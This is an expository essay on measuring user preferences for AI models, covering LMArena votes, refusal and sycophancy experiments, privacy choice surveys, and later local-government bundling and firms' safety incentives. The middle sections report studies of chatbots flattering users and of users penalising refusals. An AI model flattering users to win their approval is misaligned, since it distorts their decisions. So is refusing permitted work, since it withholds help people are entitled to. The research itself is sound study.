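LMArena is a public website where people compare AI models without knowing which is which. A user types a request, sees answers from two AI models that the site picked at random, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Only then does the site reveal the names. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate what people want from an AI model. The dataset covers about 242,000 comparisons, and the main estimates use about 85,000 of them. The method has five steps:

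1. Describe each answer by its style, including its length, its reading difficulty, its use of tables and bold text, and whether its tone is positive, assertive or tentative.
2. Describe each AI model by its capability, including its test scores and whether it works through a problem before answering.
3. Find the weights on style and capability that best explain the votes. The weights can differ between people and between requests, since a table may help someone comparing phones and annoy someone who wants a poem.
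4. Use the weights to calculate how much better off the average user was with the AI models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024.
5. Repeat the calculation as if the 2025 models still wrote in the average style of 2024. Caoui attributes the gain that remains to intelligence and the rest to style.

Behind the third step is an equation much like the one for the parent, the accountant and the novelist, but without a price:

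utility = (style weights × style) + (capability weights × capability) + unmeasured quality + chance.

On Caoui's scale, the average user's benefit rose from 4.60 to 6.35. If the models' style had stayed as it was in 2024, the benefit would have risen only to 5.66, so intelligence accounts for about 61 percent of the gain. The share is 71 percent for coding and 56 percent for practical advice. These figures are based on people picking the best model for each request. If they stay with one provider, the overall share is 58 percent.

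Caoui converts the gain into money using a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 a month of value from AI models in 2024. The 38 percent gain is then worth about $37 a month, roughly $23 from intelligence and $15 from style. No user in the data paid anything, so the accuracy of these dollar figures depends on the survey estimate.

The remaining 39 percent covers tone, readability and formatting. It doesn't measure how much users value a model's values, because a model can put its answers in neat tables whatever its moral or political outlook. If users preferred the political answers of newer models, that preference would count as unmeasured quality in the equation. The fifth step changes only style, so the gain would be part of the share that Caoui attributes to intelligence, which also includes the benefit of having new models to choose from.

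A tentative tone, which covers both "this might help" and "I don't know", is the closest thing to a model value in the data. Voters disliked it. Caoui's estimate implies that if two answers were otherwise identical, the tentative one would win about 45 percent of the votes that went to either. But voters who can't check the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to one that admits uncertainty, so this is weak evidence that people want AI models to guess.

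Hiding the models' names keeps brand from influencing the votes, which helps isolate reactions to the answers. But brand, price and the trouble of switching all affect what people buy, and voting is free. Most conversations on the site also end after one exchange, so people may vote weeks before they would notice flattery or a political slant.

### When the same AI model refuses and answers

AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats this as a natural experiment. The model's capability and price are the same either way, so if users behave differently after a refusal, the refusal is the likely cause.

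Kireyev applied the method to past conversations with 15 AI models, looking only at requests with some sign of risky content, and measured whether the user wrote back after the first reply. Of the 13 estimates precise enough to use, seven showed that a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write back, and six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

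This is the cleanest evidence so far on a real model value, but it measures how people react when their own requests are refused. The parent in the earlier example wants an AI model that refuses other people's requests, perhaps a teenager's, and a log of the teenager's conversations would record only their annoyance. Users may also write back when they aren't satisfied. For one version of GPT-3.5, users seemed more likely to write back after a refusal, though the estimate was very imprecise. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the same request.

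Blind votes show a similar pattern. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes, in which AI models had a win rate of 8 percent when they refused on ethical grounds, compared with 36 percent when they did not refuse. Pasch did not adjust for differences between requests that provoke refusals and other requests.

Even a refusal bundles a decision with a way of announcing it. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial help. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how often an AI declined to answer. When it seldom declined, adding an explanation made people noticeably more satisfied with the refusals, but their average satisfaction with all the answers was still slightly below that of people whose AI never declined. Some of the people who left after a refusal in Kireyev's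 data may therefore have minded the wording more than the policy.

### How much flattery people want

Researchers can also change a value deliberately by giving one AI model different instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. Before some decisions, they talked to an ordinary chatbot or to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. The gap was 59 points for the sycophantic version.

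Participants then chose whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and their choice could affect which one they got. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were slightly less willing to use it again.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the AI again.

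The studies compared different amounts of flattery, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount with a large amount, while the others compared flattery with little or none. People may like some flattery and tire of more, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing AI models may already be close to what users like best. If so, no single price applies to every point of sycophancy. A researcher who compared only a blunt AI model with a fawning one might find that people were indifferent and wrongly conclude that they didn't care about flattery.

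### What users would pay for data practices

None of these experiments included a price, so they can show which version people prefer but not what people would give up for it. The choice experiment in Zou's survey included one. Each respondent made six choices between two invented subscription plans, and could also choose neither. The plans varied independently in monthly price, whether people at the company review conversations, whether the company trains AI models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

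The analysis assumes that a plan's utility is

utility = (r × review) + (t × training) + (a × ads) + (p × price) + chance,

where review, training and ads are each 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The weights r, t, a and p are those that best explain the choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the price weight gives its value in dollars. If r were −0.56 and p were −0.05, for example, human review would do as much harm to a plan's appeal as an extra $11.20 a month.

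That is Zou's estimate for human review. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed with sensitivity.

These are the provider's practices, and an AI model could have the same values under any of them. Sponsored content comes closest to a model value, because a sponsor may influence which product the assistant recommends. But knowing that a respondent would pay $6.46 to avoid advertisements doesn't tell us what they think about refusals or political slant.

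The estimates also leave out choices of "neither", so they describe trade-offs between plans that people were willing to take. Someone who would never pay for an AI model has little effect on them. Still, the experiment shows that the method works on AI subscriptions. Human review and training on conversations often appear together in one company's privacy policy, but Zou could estimate their effects separately because the survey combined them at random. The same design could also vary how often an AI model guesses.

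### Ethical principles without a price

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment closer to the question of values. In it, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia each made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or avoiding harm.

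Privacy had the largest average weight, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest. By these estimates, about 56 percent of people would choose a system that promised privacy over an otherwise identical one that promised solidarity.

The average hides large disagreements. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups according to their choices:

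| Group | Share of participants | What they favored |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Little except responsibility, and that only slightly |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Most principles, especially fairness |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy, by a wide margin |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm, by a wide margin |

About 89 percent of the time, someone in the safety-conscious group would choose a system that promised to avoid harm over one that promised solidarity. In the largest group, almost nothing on the list affected the choice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people leave ethics to regulators. Some of them may also have been clicking without much thought, which would produce the same near-zero weights.

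The experiment didn't vary capability or price, so participants could only give up one principle for another. It can rank the principles but can't show whether a user who cares most about privacy would accept worse medical advice, or pay a dollar, to get more of it. Hardly anyone opposes these principles. Preferences about model values such as strictness are harder to measure, because some users would pay for a stricter model and others for a less strict one.

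### Bids for AI models with different training

In two other studies, people bid for AI models they had tried or whose answers they had read. Both studies described a method in which a computer draws a price at random. Anyone who bids at least that much buys at that price, and everyone else pays nothing. If a week of access is worth $5 to someone, bidding $7 risks having to buy at $6, and bidding $3 risks missing a bargain at $4, so an honest bid is best. However, nobody in either study had to pay.

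In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models without knowing which was which. In different rounds, participants discussed their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and anything they liked. One model was an ordinary version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Another had extra post-training on ratings from a varied group of people, and a third had also adapted to the participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth had only a written description of the participant to work from.

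On average, people bid $0.43 a week (about $1.90 a month) more for the individually adapted version than for ordinary Llama, and $0.33 a week (about $1.40 a month) more for the version trained on everyone's ratings. The weekly difference of $0.10, which is the extra value of adapting to the individual, was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. People bid $0.22 a week less for the version with the written description than for ordinary Llama.

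The first three AI models started from the same base, so this design holds much of capability fixed and changes the stage of training that most affects values. But the two retrained models also wrote longer answers, gave more specific advice, flattered people more and acted more like a friend than the other two. Each of these traits was associated with higher ratings, specific advice most strongly. The $0.43 is therefore the price of another bundle, and people could be paying mostly for useful detail and getting the flattery with it.

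In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 Americans to rate answers from four leading AI models, with the models' names again hidden, and to bid up to $15 for access to the one they chose. The average bid was $6.70. An extra point for style on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid about 52 cents higher, but the uncertainty range is roughly −$0.76 to $1.79. The sample is too small to show whether people pay for style.

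More important for studies of values, Karim also found that participants who rated an answer as clear usually rated it as well written and original too, as if they applied one overall impression to every question. Asking such people to rate each attribute won't recover separate values, so researchers have to change one attribute and see whether the choice changes.

### Why a stated premium can vanish at purchase

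Most users in Zou's survey were concerned about their data, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The same people said they would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review. Some of the difference arises because respondents didn't have to pay the amount they named, but people can also answer a survey sincerely and then buy something else.

Suppose a user says in a survey that an AI model that admits ignorance would be worth $6 a month more to her than one that guesses. She was told to assume the difference was real. In the market she has only the provider's word for it, and if she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the claim is true, the difference is worth $3 to her. A rival model at the same price guesses more but is better at coding, which is worth $5 to her, so she buys the rival. Her purchase shows no premium for admitting ignorance, although her survey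 answer was sincere.

She might not even make this calculation. A choice experiment shows people each attribute, while a subscription page may list the price and the number of messages but nothing about guessing. And if the value mainly protects other people, a buyer who sincerely supports it may see little point in being the only one who pays for it.

Behavior can differ from stated preferences even without a purchase. In *PRISM-X*, people's favorite model was the same by ratings and by bids 72 percent of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behavior, such as which model they wrote to first or most, only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two random picks from four. Behavior isn't necessarily the better guide, because people may write more to a model either because they like it or because it keeps getting their requests wrong.

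The choices people make during a conversation also don't always reflect what they would want on reflection. Participants who chose the sycophantic AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wanted useful advice might later regret that choice.

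### A study that would separate all three

No published study appears to randomize an AI model's values together with its capability and price. Each of the main attempts leaves out at least one of them:

| Study | What varied | Capability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caoui | Style of answers | Varied | None |
| Kireyev | Refusals | Fixed | None |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Sycophancy | Same base model | None |
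| Zou | Data practices | Not included | Random but hypothetical |
| Carroll and colleagues | Ethical principles | Not included | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Post-training | Mostly fixed | Hypothetical bids |

A study that filled the gap could start with two open-weight AI models from the same family, one clearly more capable than the other. The researchers would post-train each into a version that guesses when it doesn't know a fact and a version that admits ignorance. Capability and guessing would no longer go together in the resulting four models. The training in *PRISM-X* changed much more than one trait, so before using the models, the researchers would have to check that the new training had not also changed the length of the answers, the tone or the number of correct facts.

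Participants would first say what they wanted from an AI model, then use two of the four models for a week each, with the brand names hidden. Next, they would see a random monthly price for each, such as $5, $10 or $15, and choose one or neither. They would pay from an allowance of real money and keep whatever they didn't spend. They could still use free chatbots, as they can in the market, so "neither" would be a serious option.

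Suppose that at equal capability and price, 58 percent of buyers choose the version that admits ignorance, and that the share falls to 50 percent when that version costs $4 a month more. The median buyer then values the difference at $4 a month. The researchers could also test whether this amount changes with capability. Users might pay more for candor in a weaker AI model, because it more often doesn't know the answer, and then no single figure would describe the value of candor.

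A random half of the participants would see an accurate label showing each model's guessing rate. If only people who saw the label paid extra, the others probably hadn't noticed the difference. If neither group did, participants probably didn't care much about it. Sales data can't separate these two explanations, and a provider would want to respond to them differently.

The study would need about 1,200 people, each making one choice, to reliably detect that 54 percent prefer one version, when indifference would give 50 percent. Detecting the same preference in a group that makes up 10 percent of users would take about 12,000 people, unless the researchers recruit that group specially. Small studies will therefore tend to miss minorities with strong views, like the 8 percent whom Carroll and colleagues call safety-conscious.

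Guessing is a fairly easy value to study first. Refusals are harder because, as Kireyev points out, testing a more lenient policy means answering risky requests that the AI model would otherwise refuse. Researchers could avoid this by varying only how often the model refuses harmless requests, but they would learn nothing about the refusals that matter most for safety. Political slant is also harder, because a week with a slanted model might change participants' opinions. Researchers would have to tell them about the slant afterwards.

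## Splitting the bundle and what it costs

Researchers can split a bundle in an experiment, and governments and companies can split one in real life by letting people choose some attributes separately from others. Splitting a bundle can give people a better match or show observers what those people want, though it doesn't always do both. But people may also stop paying for the parts that mostly benefit others.

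### Special-purpose districts

American local government is already partly split up. A special-purpose district provides one service, such as fire protection, parks or libraries, and often levies its own tax. *A Spatial Theory of Overlapping Local Governments* (Ruggieri, 2024) reports that the number of these districts has grown more than fourfold in about eighty years, while the number of counties, cities and townships has hardly changed.

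Residents still face a bundle when separate governments provide different services, because they can't pick their districts one by one. In *Piling On*, Berry (2008) gives the example of a home buyer who would get schools from one government and other services from another, and would have to accept both to buy the house.

The split can help an observer, though. Ruggieri illustrates his theory with two cities and two school districts whose borders cross, creating four areas. A family can combine either city with either school district, so an observer can make the kind of comparison that Schönholzer made around Saratoga. About 40 percent of the districts in Berry's data have the same borders as a city or county, so they add no new combinations.

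### Overspending from a shared tax base

A park district and a library district that cover the same streets can't compete for residents the way two towns can, because every family there pays taxes to both. Berry compares the result to overfishing, in which each boat takes too much because all the boats share the loss.

Suppose a town of 1,000 households has separate districts for parks, libraries and fire protection. Each district considers a project that would cost every household $100 in tax. For each project, 300 keen households would get $150 of benefit each, and the other 700 would get $20 each. No household is keen on more than one project. Each project would bring $59,000 of benefits for $100,000 of tax, so none is worth having. But if only the keen households vote in each district's election, all three projects go ahead. A household that is keen on one of them then gets $190 of benefits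 for $300 of tax, and the 100 households that are keen on none get $60. If the town had held a single vote on all three projects together, every household would have had reason to reject them.

Elections for these districts attract few voters. Berry cites an estimate that turnout of 2 to 5 percent is not unusual. Berry also cites a finding that members of teachers' unions were two to seven times as likely as other registered voters to vote in California school district elections.

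To test the theory, Berry compared 2,910 American counties, mostly using data from 2002. No national source gives the boundaries of most special districts, so he measured overlap by dividing the number of single-purpose governments that can tax by the number of municipalities. He related this ratio to the total revenue per resident that a county's local governments raised themselves, and controlled for income, education, age, population and other characteristics.

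Counties with four overlapping districts per municipality raised $137 to $402 more per resident than counties with one, depending on the statistical method. That is roughly 10 to 25 percent of what the median county raised. Berry's headline figure is about 10 percent.

Residents who want more spending may also create more districts, which would produce the same pattern. Berry addressed this by using only the differences in overlap that he could predict from state laws on forming local governments or, in another version, from overlap in 1972. The effect remained and was somewhat larger. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a county's residents can favor higher spending for more than thirty years.

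Berry also found little support for more favorable explanations of the extra revenue. Counties with more overlap did not provide more kinds of service. Districts that shared a city's or county's borders had at least as large an effect on revenue as the others, so the extra money doesn't seem to come from fitting services to local tastes. However, he lacked border data for many districts.

Berry leaves open whether the extra spending is wasteful. If towns keep taxes too low because they are competing for businesses, overlapping districts might bring spending closer to the right level. In Ruggieri's theoretical model, however, overlap raises spending and taxes and leaves households worse off. When a district in the model raises its tax, house values fall, which reduces the tax base of every government that overlaps with it. Some of the cost therefore falls on people outside the district, who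 had no vote on the tax.

This problem doesn't carry over to AI, because providers cannot tax anyone. A person who pays three providers can cancel any one of them.

### Choosing a service without moving

Residents would have more control if they could change one service without moving. Moving is a poor way to choose services. Muldoon's *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* cites Census figures showing that people most often moved for a nicer house and least often because they were dissatisfied with public services. Only about a fifth of the people who wanted to move did so.

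Some American families can already choose a school without moving. A commenter on the 2022 Econlib post about Kling's objection had a daughter at a charter school (a publicly funded, independently run school) outside the family's district. But Berry notes that vouchers, which put public money toward a school the family chooses, usually allow a choice within a district but not between districts.

We can learn more about what a family wants from a school if it can choose one without changing its home, taxes or neighbors. But public schools charge no fee, so the choice doesn't show how much the family would pay. Popular schools may have waiting lists instead, though the Econlib reader's daughter got in easily because the pandemic had eliminated the list. School choice also makes house prices less informative. If children on the Elm side of the street can attend Oak School, houses on the Oak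 side may lose their premium even though parents value the school as much as before.

The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed extending this kind of choice to government in general. Their "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions" would each perform one task over whatever area suited it, and people or communities could choose which ones to join. In *A Utopia?*, Frey argues that a government doesn't need a monopoly over its territory. Two school governments could therefore compete for families on the same street. A district that overspent could then lose members, which would answer part of Berry's complaint.

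There is little evidence on how well this works. Friedrich's *Legal European Company Forms to Realize Cross Border FOCJ* says that school jurisdictions of this type exist in Switzerland and the United States. But the 2000 article *States Markets and Beyond* assessed the proposal on conceptual grounds, for lack of actual evidence.

In *Theory of Unbundled and Non-Territorial Governance*, the economist Trent MacDonald analyzes splitting up the functions of government and giving them to jurisdictions that have no territory. Goodman suggested this on Econlib as an answer to Kling's objection. In *Cryptosecession and the limits of taxation*, MacDonald and Potts (2016) model people who can partly leave a government without moving. In their model, governments become less able to exploit taxpayers as leaving gets easier, and eventually can't exploit them at all.

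Another Econlib reader, Christophe Biocca, gave the private jurisdiction of Próspera as a working example. By his account, businesses there can choose a regulatory code from an existing developed country, so a hospital under Swedish rules can hire a cleaning company under American ones. But the hospital must still take the Swedish code as a whole, so it has exchanged a large bundle for a smaller one.

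Letting families quit a service district without moving also brings back the free-rider problem that Tiebout was trying to solve. A family that quits a library district loses its library cards, so its choice is still evidence of how much it values the library. But a family can stop paying for streetlights and still walk home under them, so its choice to leave that district may wrongly suggest that it doesn't value the lights.

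Muldoon argues that when people settle disagreements by forming separate clubs or towns, those left outside may lose political influence as well as money. For example, families who build a private pool no longer need to campaign for a public one, so people who can't afford to join lose allies. Muldoon still thinks splitting up authority has benefits, and looks for ways to keep them while reducing the harm to outsiders.

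### A different AI model for each task

AI users can split their bundle by using different models for different tasks, as about 43 percent did in Zou's survey. This can reveal preferences that a single choice would not. The parent in the invented market chose AI model A for its capability, although they wanted more refusals. Suppose they can pay per request, at the same price for either model, and use A for work and B for a child's homework. Choosing B shows that, for homework, a point of strictness is worth more than half as much to them as a point of capability.

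The parent still chooses a bundle within each task. They may use B for homework because it explains things patiently or has better parental controls. Choosing by task therefore reveals more about values only when the tasks differ in how much those values matter. Someone who uses one AI model for coding and another for translation has probably revealed more about the models' skills than about their values.

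Some developers leave the choice to a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap AI model and hard ones to a stronger model. This saves money but reveals little about which values people want in a model. If a developer sets the router to pick the cheapest model that is accurate enough, its choices reflect only price and accuracy.

### The same AI model at different hosts

Open-weight models allow another kind of split. A customer can choose the AI model first and then choose which company runs it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, tested six such models at competing hosts, in three rounds over 43 days. They sent each request to a specific host and recorded the accuracy, price, speed and availability. Some of their results were:

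| AI model and task | Hosts tested | Range of accuracy | Highest price ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, classification | 9 | 100% at every host | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 11 | 40% to 75% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 5 | 56% to 85% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, math | 7 | 100% at every host | 2.3 |

The same weights can give different results because hosts run them differently. For example, some hosts store the weights less precisely to save memory, and software and time limits also vary between hosts. One host's version of Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems that required several steps of reasoning.

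A higher price usually bought faster answers but not better ones. In larger tests, the median correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Customers could do much better by measuring hosts' accuracy and availability. The cheapest host that was available over 90 percent of the time and within five points of the best accuracy typically cost half as much as the most expensive host. But customers would have to keep measuring, because the best choice changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases within the first 13 days.

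These differences make it harder to learn what customers think of an AI model. A customer who tries Llama through a bad host may conclude that Llama is bad at math and leave. An observer who doesn't know which host the customer used might think they left because of Llama's refusals or political answers.

Hosts might also differ in how their models treat sensitive requests. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) list safety wrappers, the protections a host adds around an AI model, among the things that can vary. Their data, from their own company's service, covered features such as price, speed and the length of text a host accepts. They found that sending requests to better-suited hosts could cut the cost of one model by 37.8 percent. Neither study measured refusals, political slant or other model values.

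The choice of host is mostly a matter of convenience, since an AI model's values usually stay roughly the same across hosts. Customers' choices would reveal more about the values they prefer if one host offered two versions of a model that differed only in their post-training, at the same price and speed. For example, picking the less flattering version would reveal something about how much flattery a customer wants.

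User settings also partly split the bundle. A user who asks for less flattery keeps the same AI model at the same price, so the request is fairly clear evidence of what they want. But a setting can only adjust behavior within the limits set by training.

### How a private good can pay for a public one

The free rider under the streetlights illustrates the best argument for keeping some bundles together. Banzhaf explains that a seller can pay for a public good by tying it to a private good that people have to buy. This works best under a condition called weak complementarity, which means that a consumer doesn't care about one good unless they also consume the other. Banzhaf's simple example is someone who doesn't care about jam unless they have bread. If u(x, q) is a person's utility from an amount x of the private good and a quality q of the public good, then for any two qualities q₁ and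 q₂,

u(0, q₁) = u(0, q₂).

Someone who buys none of the private good gains nothing when the public good improves.

In Banzhaf's ecotourism example, the elephants are the public good and the lodge is the private one. Suppose 1,000 visitors a year will each pay $300 more for a room if there are elephants nearby, and protecting the elephants' habitat costs $200,000. The owner collects an extra $300,000, so protecting the habitat is profitable. If the owner asked for donations instead, people could free ride.

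Banzhaf also describes a real case in which a developer outbid the state for Spring Island, South Carolina, then developed only 500 of its 5,500 possible lots and gave the rest to a land trust. Buyers would pay so much more to live beside a nature preserve that the 500 lots were worth more than all 5,500 would have been without it. Towns similarly bundle public goods with housing, which makes residents' choices hard to interpret but also gets residents to pay for those goods.

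The argument has limits. If two lodges split the visitors, 500 each, each lodge earns only $150,000 from the elephants, so neither will protect the habitat alone. Many people who will never visit may also want the elephants to survive. Weak complementarity doesn't hold for them, and a lodge can't charge them.

Both limits apply to AI safety work. Some of it, such as training that prevents dangerous medical advice, benefits the user, but some protects people who don't use the model, and the developer can't charge them through a subscription.

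Bundling can still pay for work that benefits outsiders. Suppose a provider's safety work costs $1 a month per subscriber and is worth $0.40 to the subscriber and $3 to other people. If the provider sold it as an optional extra for $1, only subscribers who cared about those other people would buy it, and even they might leave someone else to pay. If the provider includes it and raises the price from $20 to $21, each subscriber is $0.60 a month worse off. Anyone who prefers this AI model to its rivals by more than that will stay.

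The same slack lets a town with a beautiful beach waste some of its residents' money, but here it pays for something worth more than it costs. The slack is limited because a rival that leaves out the safety work can charge less. An observer also can't tell whether subscribers who stay support the safety work, since they had no chance to refuse it.

Moonshot bundled reduced hacking skill with the rest of Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way. If it had also released a version with the full hacking skill, most customers would have had little selfish reason to choose the weaker one.

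### Whether firms would pay for safety

The prediction that few customers would buy safety separately may be too pessimistic when the customers are businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can pay for safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for additional training of its own.

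Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and it doesn't count their losses. With m firms, let γ measure how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. A reduction in one firm's costs is then worth

(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

times as much to that firm as to the industry. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If the cost of accidents halves whenever the amount of safety training doubles, the training a firm wants rises with the square root of this ratio. Each firm then wants about 53 percent more training than would be best for the industry.

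Adding competitors may not always make AI safer. It also reduces each firm's profits, which in Tsoy's model can lower total investment in safety.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save ten firms $2 million each, and they have no cheaper way to get the same result. The provider can negotiate fees worth only 40 percent of the savings, or $8 million, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would have paid the full cost together, but each negotiates its fee separately.

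Tsoy's results therefore partly contradict the case for bundling, because firms will pay for safety when accidents cost them money, even when no one forces them to. But the model is theoretical and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare ignores the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, whereas Moonshot's cuts removed a skill that some defenders wanted. The argument for bundling is strongest in the cases that Tsoy doesn't cover, where the harm falls on outsiders and the buyer gives something up to prevent it.

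The model also suggests that splitting an AI model from its developer can reduce safety training. If firms can threaten to switch to an open-weight model, they pay lower fees, and investment in safety stays the same. But a firm that switches generally ends up with less safety training, because it no longer benefits from what the provider would have spent on safety for all its customers.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard, for either the provider or the firms, would not reduce total investment and could raise it. A common standard would also stop rivals from undercutting a provider by skipping safety work. But if the standard is too strict, firms may not adopt the AI model, or the provider may leave the market.
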